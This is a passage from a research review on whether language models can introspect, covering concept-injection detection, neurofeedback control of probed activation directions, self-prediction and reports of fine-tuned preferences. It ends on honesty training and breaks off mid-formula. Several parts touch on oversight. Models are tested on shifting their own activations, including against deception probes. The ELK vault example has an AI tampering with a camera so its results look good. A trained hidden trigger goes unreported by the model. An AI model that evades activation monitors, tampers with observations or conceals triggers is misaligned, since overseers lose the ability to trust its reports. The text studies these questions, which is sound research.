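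In other models, default answers do not reveal whether internal states have been altered. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal states of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters while they worked on benchmark questions, then asked whether their computation had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the models' reports were no better than chance (AUC 0.5007). Yet linear probes on the altered states identified the interventions with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the intervention strength, and a model fine-tuned to report such changes classified all 200 test trials correctly. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, likewise found that small models can learn to detect steering reliably. In Qwen2.5-7B, the yes-or-no answer never varied, but the model's confidence in it separated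 altered from unaltered runs with an AUC of 0.647, so some of the information reached the output without changing the answer.

### Apples

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected the injection and named the concept correctly, so the successes don't show whether one mechanism does both. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that detection gives the model little information about which concept was injected. On their account, the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is, and the guess is correct only because steering makes the model likely to talk about the concept anyway.

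The tests covered two very large open models and 821 concepts. The rates below exclude incoherent responses and come from the best layer for each measure.

| Measurement | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Correct naming | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong names | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The wrong names are their most striking evidence. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts Qwen named, 3,542 were "apple", a word to which it also gives a probability of 97% when asked to name any word. Even excluding "apple", the wrong names tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the model had partial access to the content, we would expect more near misses, such as "stone" for "quarries".

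Two features of the analysis weaken this inference. Wrong names come only from trials where naming failed, so they provide little evidence about the trials where it succeeded. The model that graded the answers was also instructed to be extremely lenient, so it may have marked some near misses as correct. The wrong answers would then be missing cases that suggest partial access.

Two other experiments, which don't depend on wrong names, affected naming more than detection. Lederman and Mahowald first replaced the model's "Ok" with the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread". This raised correct naming in Qwen by up to 17.7 percentage points but detection by at most 11.4, and still produced no false alarms. They then tried stopped steering at the end of the prompt. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later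 layers. The model also often claimed detection with its first word and named a concept only later. Wrong names appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answers, while correct ones took about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for injections at layer 35.

Detection is also less specific than the false-alarm rates suggest. During injections at layer 30, Qwen said in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either of these, but at many other layers it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection. Some of its detections therefore reflect a bias towards answering "yes" to strange questions, which Lindsey's ordinary control questions might not have revealed.

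### One bit out of three

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that information about an injected concept survives after steering stops and can influence an answer. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first turn of a fixed conversation, then removed the steering vector before asking about the concept. By then, the only traces of it were in the stored results from earlier tokens, which later tokens can attend to.

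When asked plainly whether it detected an injection, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, those probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. The logit lens showed a strong "yes" around layer 60 of 64 that faded in the last few layers. But in Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because the false alarm rate rose to 97%.

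To measure how well the model could identify an injected concept, the researchers injected one of nine concepts and asked the model to pick it by number from a shuffled list. They read the probabilities of the numbers at layer 62 and calculated the mutual information between the injected concept and the answer. With nine equally likely concepts, the maximum is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The mutual information was 0.61 bits with the plain question about injected thoughts, 1.05 bits with the explanatory document and 1.66 bits with the best of 24 prompts. A readout that always identified which of three groups of three the concept belonged to, but nothing more, would provide log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

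With the prompt that gave 1.05 bits, the model assigned the right answer an average probability of about 30% across the nine concepts, compared with 11% for guessing. The probability was 99.7% for "programming" and 95.6% for "truth", but only 5.9% for "death" and 0.2% for "bread". The model also often answered "programming" or "truth" when the concept was something else. A result of 1.05 bits therefore doesn't mean that the model could usually name the concept, because wrong answers also add to mutual information if they vary consistently with the concept. Hewitt's unk box is similar, since it carries the solution in words that nobody has agreed on.

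These results are compatible with most of Lederman and Mahowald's claims. A concept can persist in the stored states and affect a choice from a list, while the mechanism that answers "yes" responds only to the disturbance. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that persistence is not the same as recognition. Their evidence for a shared mechanism is that prompts that improved detection in the 32B model also tended to raise the mutual information (correlation 0.68). They found no significant correlation in two larger models, and detection was at chance on the prompt with the highest mutual information.

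### Naming without noticing

Steering a model towards "bread" makes it more likely to write about bread in any context, so it is likely to answer "bread" when a prompt asks what a thought is about. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) isolates this effect by having two models continue an answer that already claimed the model had detected a thought about a certain word. With an injection of "lightning", both models ranked that word first in their entire vocabulary. Without the injection, they ranked it 18,967th and 25,338th. Across all concepts, the injected word came first in 49 of 101 cases for one model and 93 of 99 for the other. The models never had to decide whether there had been an injection, so even near-perfect naming would not be evidence that they could detect one.

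Having the model choose a number from a shuffled list rules out the simplest version of this explanation, because a tendency to say "truth" doesn't make the model more likely to say "6". But the model may treat the injected concept as a topic of the conversation and choose the item that matches it best. People answer questions about a text's topic in the same way, without examining their own minds.

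Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a similar doubt about detection. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but its hidden states were left unaltered. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had passed the original test with few false alarms, but they often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When given a separate option for manipulation through text, neither model could reliably distinguish it from manipulation of its hidden states.

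Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that text also changes hidden states, so a model might detect the change correctly and be wrong only about its source. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly counts as introspective access as long as the report depends on an internal change and does not merely translate it into words. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own state as a state, and they note that a rule that printed a warning whenever a hidden state became too large would detect injections without representing anything in this way. The circuit in Gemma is more complicated than that rule, but nothing known about it requires more than detecting anomalies. The model's report that something has changed is still grounded, because the change causes the report through this circuit. There is much weaker evidence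 that a model's description of the injected content is grounded in the same way.

### Injected and natural states

Models don't encounter injections in training. An injected vector can be unusually strong, has no source in the text, stays the same from token to token, and lacks everything else the model would have computed about a concept that arose naturally. A mechanism for detecting states that don't fit their context could therefore be good at detecting injections but useless for reporting ordinary states, which do fit. Lindsey adds that a vector may have meanings for the model besides the intended one, and that the prompt prepares the model for the task. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, affirmative answers rose from 20% without injection to 42% with it, but just 2 of 50 suggested awareness of the concept.

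The experiment with the planted word is closer to normal use, because Opus 4.1 disowned the word without any injection, and that ability is useful to a model when users insert words into its responses. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tried a more natural kind of change. They processed the first turn with a copy of their Qwen model that narrow fine-tuning had caused to misbehave broadly. The original model then answered questions about what had happened, using stored states that came from the other model's processing of the text rather than from an added vector. The probability of "yes" rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points on questions about the intervention and by 11.9 points on unrelated questions with no clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

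## Neurofeedback: can a model report or control a probed direction?

Neurofeedback experiments use the hidden states that ordinary text produces, whereas concept injection uses states that an experimenter has altered. In one version of the original neuroscience method, a volunteer in a brain scanner tries to make a circle on a screen as large as possible. A classifier sets the circle's size from the volunteer's brain activity. Nobody tells the volunteer which pattern of activity enlarges the circle, but people can learn to produce it by trial and error. With a language model, researchers choose a direction in the hidden states, score sentences by their position along it, and ask the model to predict or change the score.

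### Labelling sentences by a direction

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, built their task from 1,200 short first-person accounts of acceptable or unacceptable behaviour. They used half of the accounts to find directions and half to test models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. For each sentence, they averaged one layer's hidden states over all the tokens to get a single list of numbers, h̄. They then projected it onto a direction w and compared the result with the median for all sentences:

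a = w · h̄

label = 1 if a is at or above the median, otherwise 0

One direction came from a linear probe trained to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. The other seven were principal components between the 1st and the 512th. The first principal component is the direction along which the hidden states vary most, the second captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The late ones capture very little variation, and most have no obvious meaning.

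The prompt contained up to 256 sentences with their labels. It described each label as a score of "the activation of your brain" and left the model to work out what the score measured. In the reporting task, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence. In the explicit control task, it had to write a sentence that would get a given label. In the implicit control task, the researchers supplied the sentence, and the model had to shift its hidden states towards a given label while processing it. They measured control by

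d = (mean of a when aiming for 1 − mean of a when aiming for 0) / standard deviation of a

### How many directions can a model report?

Llama-3.1-8B's reporting accuracy rose with the number of examples. It was highest for the moral direction, and higher for early components than for late ones. It was well below that of an ideal observer, a linear classifier fitted directly to the hidden states. Ji-An and colleagues inferred that the model can monitor only a small part of its internal activity.

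Control was also strongest along the moral direction and weakest along the late components. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote its own sentences, it could push its hidden states beyond their usual range along the moral direction. The effects were much smaller with supplied sentences. To estimate how many directions a model can control, the researchers divided a prompt's effect on its target component by its average effect on all components. The ratio was above 1 for components up to the 32nd and below 1 for the 128th and 512th. They concluded that the controllable space has between 32 and 128 dimensions, compared with the 4,096 numbers in each hidden state of the 8B model.

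That estimate is rough because it rests on only seven components. Prompts aimed at an early component also usually moved that component less than prompts aimed at other directions did, which is hard to reconcile with precise control. The model's reports may fall short of the ideal observer's because the model learns poorly from examples, even if it can monitor much of its activity. It has to work out the classification from examples in its prompt, whereas the ideal observer is a fitted probe.

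### The words can reveal the label

If sentences about helping strangers are labelled 1 and sentences about cheating are labelled 0, anyone who reads the examples can predict the next label. Singh and colleagues tested whether the text could explain the models' success. For the moral direction, they shuffled the labels before training the probe, much as control tasks use random labels to check part-of-speech probes. This produced a direction that no longer matched a topic, and the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always giving the more common label.

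For the principal components, Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on the words' input vectors, before any layer had processed them. These probes predicted the labels at least as well as the models did, so the reporting task doesn't require access to later hidden states, though the models may still have had it. The result with shuffled labels is also ambiguous, because a direction fitted to random labels may capture too little variation to be easy to report.

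### Privileged access and temperature

A convincing test would need a label that the text does not reveal. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own mental states that other people lack. For example, I can tell that I am hungry without watching how I behave, while you would have to infer it from what I do or say. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) includes privileged access in its definition of introspection, under which a model introspects if it obtains information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation.

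*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition of introspection that requires only an accurate report caused by the state it describes. Song and colleagues object that this definition would count someone as introspecting if they woke up, read a thermometer that an experimenter had used on them in their sleep, and correctly concluded that they had a fever.

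The main example also concerns temperature, here the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among likely next tokens. Comsa and Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its own temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated this with four GPT and Gemini models but sometimes asked for a "crazy" or a "factual" sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

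Models were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from the same prompt and sentence. But none of these judgements beat chance, so the comparison was not a demanding test. Temperature is also an unusual case because it takes effect after the last layer, when the model picks a token. It can influence later hidden states only through the chosen tokens, so the models had little other evidence of it.

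### Does the report depend on the hidden state?

The best evidence for monitoring comes from *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* by Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026). They asked a model factual questions, often adding a false claim, such as that an encyclopedia gives New York as the capital of France. They used Patchscopes to measure how often the model's hidden states could be decoded as "Paris" or as "New York" while it reasoned about its answer. They labeled these measurements low, medium or high, then gave the model 30 labeled examples and asked it to predict the labels for new questions.

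Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But Singh and colleagues found that probes given only the input vectors of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 48% to 57% of the time.

Two other results are harder to explain from the text alone. On 356 questions where the two models' measurements disagreed, each model predicted its own labels better than the other model's. Inserting a hidden state that encoded the false answer, without changing the text, raised the share of questions for which Gemma rated that answer "high" from 17% to 47%. Inserting a state for an unrelated entity had little effect.

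The reports therefore depend on the hidden states. But they would also depend on them if the model were only judging how prominent New York is in the question, because a model processes all text through its hidden states. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of ordinary computation could explain the result.

### The same sentence fifty times

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that supplying the sentence, as Ji-An and colleagues did in the implicit task, isn't a sufficient safeguard when testing control. After seeing the labelled examples, a model may plan to write a sentence of the right kind, and traces of that plan could remain in its hidden states when it processes the supplied words.

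They therefore removed the examples. They told the model to maximize a score while always answering with the same sentence, and after each answer they showed it only a number from 0 to 100:

score = 100p, or 100 − 100p in sessions that rewarded the opposite

Here p is the probability that a probe assigns to a property of the sentence, such as positive sentiment, based on the hidden states. Other sessions used random scores. A reader of the conversation can't tell what the probe measures, but the model could in principle find out by relating the scores to its own hidden states.

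The study covered two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two Qwen3 models (8 and 32 billion), with five layers in each. The probes measured sentiment, moral acceptability and truth. Each session lasted 50 turns. Aoki and colleagues compared the probe's reading and the model's verdict about the sentence, such as "positive" or "negative", between sessions with opposite rewards.

The difference was statistically significant in the rewarded direction in 45 of 120 tests, but it was always less than half a standard deviation of the probe's reading. Sentiment accounted for 24 of the significant results and truth for only 8. Among the models, Qwen3-8B had 19 and Qwen3-32B had 6. Telling the models that the score came from a probe on their activations didn't help, and the number of significant results fell to 38.

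Some of the probe's readings shifted away from the rewarded direction, which makes these results look even less like control. The tests were one-sided for shifts in the rewarded direction, so a p-value very close to 1 indicates a clear shift the other way. Of the 60 tests on the probe's reading, 24 found a significant shift in the rewarded direction, and at least 11 had p-values of 0.996 or higher. When the scores came from layer 8 of Qwen3-8B, the model's verdicts moved in the rewarded direction for all three properties, while the probe's readings moved in the opposite direction. The feedback seems to have affected the hidden states without giving the models reliable control over them.

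Aoki and colleagues accept that failure on this task doesn't rule out the ability. Trial and error requires varied attempts, and a model that copies one sentence and always chooses its most likely token has few ways to vary what it does. But people in neurofeedback experiments also see the same stimulus on every trial and still learn.

### Choosing sentences or processing them differently

A model could raise its score by learning from the conversation which sentences score high, by using its own hidden states to choose sentences, or by processing the same sentence differently. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, ran two experiments to distinguish these explanations.

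In the first experiment, a "writer" model produced the sentences and saw their scores, which came from the hidden states of a "subject" model. Each of five models wrote for every model, including itself, for 20 turns. A writer that is a different model from the subject can learn from the scores but has no access to the subject's hidden states.

The researchers used 42 measures, most of them designed to be hard to guess from the text. Some were random directions among the less important principal components, and others measured how sharply the hidden states change direction from one token to the next. They scaled each measure so that 98% of ordinary sentences fell within a range of 100 points.

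Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points in the instructed direction and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while the other three models barely moved theirs. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts. To check for any extra advantage, the researchers fitted a simple formula to the pairs in which writer and subject were different models:

effect of writer W on subject S ≈ m + a_W + b_S

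Here m is the average effect, a_W is the writer's skill and b_S is how easily the subject's scores move. If access to its own hidden states helped a writer, its effect on itself would exceed the formula's prediction. No model's effect on itself was significantly larger than predicted. But only two writers had much effect on any subject, so the test could have missed a small advantage.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave the subject the same sentence for 30 turns, with instructions to raise the score in some sessions and lower it in others. They subtracted the results of sessions with random scores, then compared the two instructions so that any drift common to both would cancel out.

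| Model | Difference between raising and lowering at turn 30 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.8 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.1 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.4 points |
| Seven other models | Within 0.2 points of zero |

The effect in the two Qwen models appeared within a few turns and lasted. In Gemma, it appeared only near the end, and only when the prompt explained how the score was computed. Qwen3-32B, the one model that Aoki and colleagues had also tested, showed no control. Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that random scores affect the hidden states differently under the two instructions, and they don't know how the scores change the way a model processes the sentence. When the scores came from probes for deception and similar concepts, no model lowered them as instructed.

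### Learning, monitoring and control

Ji-An and colleagues' results on reporting show that models can learn a label from examples. These results aren't evidence that models monitor their hidden states, because a probe on the input vectors does as well without access to later hidden states. The explicit control results likewise show that a model can write a sentence of a required kind, which an outside writer can often do too.

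Control doesn't require monitoring either. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, and their hidden states moved towards the vector for that word. Kowalski, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, found the same effect in almost every model they tested. When they told models not to think about a concept, it became as hard to detect as if the prompt had never mentioned it, but no harder. In these experiments the prompt names the concept, so the model can change its hidden states without observing them. When the sentence was fixed and models had only a score to guide them, the largest effect Baldelli and colleagues found was less than 2 points on their 100-point scale.

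## Learned preferences: when self-reports match behaviour

The scores in neurofeedback experiments describe hidden states that exist only while a model processes a text. Training leaves more lasting traces in a model's weights, such as a tendency to take risky bets. Researchers can measure this tendency from the model's choices, then ask the model about it in a new conversation where it can't see those choices. An accurate answer therefore can't come from the model rereading its own behaviour.

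### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should say "u" when asked what the second character of its response would be. The models had to answer without written reasoning.

The researchers asked for a property of the response because a model could produce the response itself by ignoring the question and continuing the quoted prompt. This shortcut might explain a result in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), where Qwen3-8B learned to begin its responses to 500 prompts with arbitrary words and could then say what its first word would be.

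Before fine-tuning, the models were about as accurate as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a second model on the same examples. The table shows the accuracy of both models on new kinds of prompts.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Its own predictions | The other model's predictions |
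|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicts itself better than the other model predicts it, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. More data didn't help much, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. Some layers would compute "Fuji" and later ones would find its second character, as when answering a two-step question. Another model can't simulate the first in this way because it may continue the prompt differently. Self-simulation would also explain why models failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation involves privileged access, but it doesn't meet their stricter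 condition that the model represent its own state as a state.

The advantage disappears for some kinds of behaviour. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Models trained on another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did. Both tasks involve comparing two responses, which may be too much to simulate in a single pass.

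### Tendencies that the training data never named

Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), asked models about their general tendencies instead of single responses. They fine-tuned the models on choices such as one between a certain reward and a 50% chance of a larger one. Some models learned to take the risky option and others the safe one. The training data never labelled the options as risky or safe, but the models could still report which tendency they had learned.

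In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated this with questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The smallest possible LoRA adapter, in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, was enough to make every response describe the trained tendency. Adding a single fixed vector to the hidden states worked equally well.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that adapters in Gemma 3 12B also act much like a fixed vector. When they applied the logit lens to the vector for safe choices, the top tokens included "cautious" and "lowering". The vector may therefore push the model towards caution in general, affecting both its bets and how it describes itself, much as an injected "bread" vector makes a model more likely to say "bread". The model could then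 report its preference accurately without examining how it makes choices.

Wang and colleagues also trained the model to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. It followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples, but when they asked whether it had such a trigger, it did worse than the original model. Betley and colleagues had more success on this test with other models.

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe another way a report can be accurate without being grounded. Training a model to make risky choices might also store the separate fact "I am risk-seeking" in the model. In that case, the model would still describe itself as risk-seeking even if it stopped taking risks. Betley and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the tendency caused the report or the same training caused both.

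Binder and colleagues have some evidence against the explanation that their model predicts its own behaviour from stored facts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed its behaviour on other prompts. Although this training included no predictions, the model's predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. However, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions but also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model behaved before the fine-tuning.

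### Preferences drawn at random

A model can also describe itself accurately by describing AI models in general. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, and compared the answers with measured rates on nine sets of tests. The correlation was only 0.24, even when the models saw the exact test questions. It was 0.28 when the models were asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general".

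Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by giving models random preferences. They invented 100 pairings of a character with a type of choice, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. Each character had five numerical weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without stating the weights.

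Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same task with open models so they could study the internal computation. In one example, the model chooses hotels for Prometheus. Suppose his weights are 90 for distance from the city centre, −100 for room size, 20 for guest rating, 70 for noise and −50 for the building's age. He likes small rooms and noise, which common sense wouldn't predict.

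Each attribute is rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible value and 1 the highest. A hotel's score is then

U = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + p₃z₃ + p₄z₄ + p₅z₅

where the p's are the weights and the z's the rescaled attributes. Suppose hotel A exceeds hotel B by half the range in both room size and guest rating, and the two are otherwise identical. The difference in score is −100 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.5 = −40, so the correct choice is B.

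To measure what the model has learned, the experimenters give it 16 new choices per character and record the probability it assigns to A each time. They then fit a logistic regression:

P(A) = σ(b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄ + b₅d₅)

Here each d is the difference between the hotels on one rescaled attribute. The fitted b's, rescaled so that the largest has size 100, are the weights implied by the model's choices. In separate conversations, the experimenters show the model a pair of hotels and ask it how heavily it weighted each attribute. They average 24 such reports.

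The invented figures below show how this could turn out for two sets of reports.

| Attribute | True weight | Implied by choices | Reports, set 1 | Reports, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 90 | 50 | −50 | 20 |
| Room size | −100 | −100 | 10 | −60 |
| Guest rating | 20 | 50 | 90 | 80 |
| Noise | 70 | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| Age | −50 | −10 | −40 | 30 |

Atkinson and colleagues define decision performance as the correlation between the true weights and those implied by the choices. Here it is 0.92. They measure faithfulness, the agreement between report and behaviour, as the correlation between the reported weights and those implied by the choices. It is 0.25 for set 1 and 0.83 for set 2. Set 2 can score this high despite having the wrong sign for the building's age, because adding a constant to all five numbers doesn't change the correlation.

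Plunkett and colleagues found that reports correlated with behaviour at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, correlated with the same behaviour at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. Fine-tuning on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. Similar training also raised the correlations for characters whose preferences the researchers had never trained, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

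### Accurate choices before accurate reports

Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B only on choices and tested it at different points in training.

| Checkpoint | Decision performance | Agreement between report and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the first checkpoint, the model already made most choices correctly but could hardly describe the preferences behind them. By the later checkpoint, its choices had improved only moderately, but its reports of those preferences had become accurate without any training on reports.

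The early figure is low partly because agreement between the models' reports and choices had declined. Before fine-tuning, most of the Qwen3 models showed some agreement, probably because common sense guided both. Training on random preferences changed the choices faster than it changed the reports. In the initial comparison of five model sizes, all the models learned to choose well, but only the 32B model's reports began to recover. In the 4B and 8B models, the correlation between reports and choices ended up negative, which the researchers can't fully explain.

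The main 32B run used training settings chosen from 15 random combinations, based on the average of decision performance and faithfulness after 2,000 steps. The settings were therefore selected partly for accurate reports, so one should not expect 0.83 from typical fine-tuning.

The early checkpoint may also have had more usable information than its immediate reports suggest. When the experimenters let the model reason in writing before reporting, agreement stayed comparatively high throughout training, without the sharp early fall, though they tested this on only one run. Written reasoning might let a model work out its weights by considering what it would choose, even if it can't state them directly.

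### Where the preferences are stored

Atkinson and colleagues removed parts of the adapter to find out what had changed between the two checkpoints. The adapter covered all 64 of the model's layers, and removing it from a layer restored that layer's original behaviour. They removed it from all layers below a cutoff, or from all layers above the cutoff, and moved the cutoff through the network. At each cutoff they measured how well the choices and the reports still matched the true weights.

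If the correlation collapses when the adapter is removed from, say, the first 30 layers, those layers must have contained something essential. The collapse occurred 5 to 6 layers earlier at the checkpoint with accurate reports than at the one with inaccurate reports. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model already has mechanisms for putting information into words, and that these can use the preferences only if training stores them in early enough layers. This resembles the reading window that Shi found for two-step questions, where an entity had to be in place before the layers that used it.

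The removal experiment only shows that location and accuracy changed together. A better test is to control where the model can store the preferences. The researchers did this with Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and didn't report accurately when they trained all of them. In one set of runs, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made the reports much more accurate than training later layers as well, and decision performance still reached at least 0.75.

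Training fewer layers also means training fewer weights, which could itself affect how well reports match behaviour. To check this, the researchers did the reverse, freezing the first k layers and training the rest. Agreement between reports and behaviour was about zero when they froze 20 or more layers, and negative when they froze 5, 10 or 15. Accurate reports therefore depended on which layers were trained, not just how many.

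Wang and colleagues found a similar dependence in another model and task. They trained Gemma 3 12B to predict the outputs of a function known only by a codename, such as f(x) = 3x + 2, then asked it to describe the function. Training an adapter in one early or middle layer produced accurate descriptions, but training adapters in all layers produced almost none. Wang and colleagues think the smaller adapter works better because it overfits less. That explanation fits Atkinson's reversed experiment less well, because training only late layers also reduces the number of trainable weights but didn't help.

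### Do choices and reports use the same weights?

Accurate reports could still come from a separately stored description of the preferences. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues compared which parts of an adapter affect choices and which affect reports. They trained small adapters, each for one new character, on top of either the early or the late checkpoint. They then selected 32 pairs in which both adapters made good choices but only the one on the late checkpoint gave accurate reports.

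For each adapter, they gradually increased its contribution from zero to full strength and estimated how much each of its outputs changed the model's answer. This gave one long list of importance scores for choices, u, and another for reports, v. They compared the lists by cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The measure is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if, for example, the tasks depend on entirely different outputs. It averaged 0.34 for the adapters with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.36).

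The importance scores also suggest that layer 38 matters most for reports in both groups of adapters. For choices, importance peaked at layer 49 in the adapters with inaccurate reports and at layer 38 in those with accurate ones. This fits the hypothesis that the reporting mechanism stays in place and works when the preferences that guide choices are stored where it can use them. The two peaks for choices come from different groups of adapters, so they don't show a preference moving within one model.

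Importance scores are estimates, so the researchers also tested them directly. They kept only the adapter's most important weight matrices for one task, switched off the rest and tested the adapter on the other task. Adapters with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the full adapter's effect.

These results are good evidence that the two tasks share more of the adapter when reports are accurate. But every adapter with accurate reports was built on the late checkpoint and every adapter with inaccurate reports on the early one, so some other effect of longer training could account for the difference in similarity. Atkinson and colleagues partly address this by comparing 100 characters within the early checkpoint, which reported some characters' preferences more accurately than others'. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was only 0.197,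 with a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375.

The similarity scores also vary too much to classify individual models reliably. The standard deviation was 0.26 among adapters with accurate reports, so many of their scores overlap with those of the other group. Some of these adapters may report correctly through a mechanism separate from the one behind their choices. A more specific test would change one preference inside the model, such as the weight on noise, and check whether the model's choices and reports change together. The Othello experiments edited single squares in this way, but Atkinson's switched whole parts of an adapter on or off.

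The hypothesis about early storage is also based on a narrow task. The preferences are five numbers combined in a simple sum, and the model reports them in the same format every time. A tendency that depends on context, like taking risks only after a trigger, may be harder for the model to report, wherever it is stored. Atkinson and colleagues also don't explain why training would move preferences to earlier layers, since the choices were already mostly right without that change.

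Gemma-4 did not show the long delay seen in Qwen3-32B. Its reports either improved along with its choices or stayed inaccurate. Among 15 training configurations across two model sizes, only runs with the 31-billion-parameter model combined decision performance of at least 0.9 with agreement of at least 0.8. In the other runs that reached this decision performance, agreement was no higher than 0.3. However, when the researchers repeated the layer-removal test on a 31B adapter with accurate reports, its preferences were again in earlier layers. The link between early storage and accurate reports may therefore be more general than the delay.

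## Honesty training: what a model can be taught to report

Plunkett and colleagues could train GPT-4o to report its preferences accurately because they had chosen those preferences and so knew the right answers. Honesty training, which rewards a model for truthful statements about its knowledge or actions, matters most where nobody has the right answers. How much it can achieve depends on whether the model contains the relevant information and can use it. If the model can use the information but doesn't report it, training may only need to make it do so more often. If the information is present but doesn't affect the model's answers, training has to connect it to them. If the information is absent, training on reports can't supply it, and the model can at best learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

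### Two reporters with the same training score

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe the main difficulty using an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's defences. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences look good only because they interfere with the camera. To predict the video correctly in these cases, the system's internal state has to reflect the interference somehow, but people who watch the video can't see it.

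The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, a second output that draws on the same internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers for scenes simple enough to check. Let z be the internal state, a the actions and v the predicted video. Two very different reporters could learn to give those answers:

direct translator: answer = T(z)

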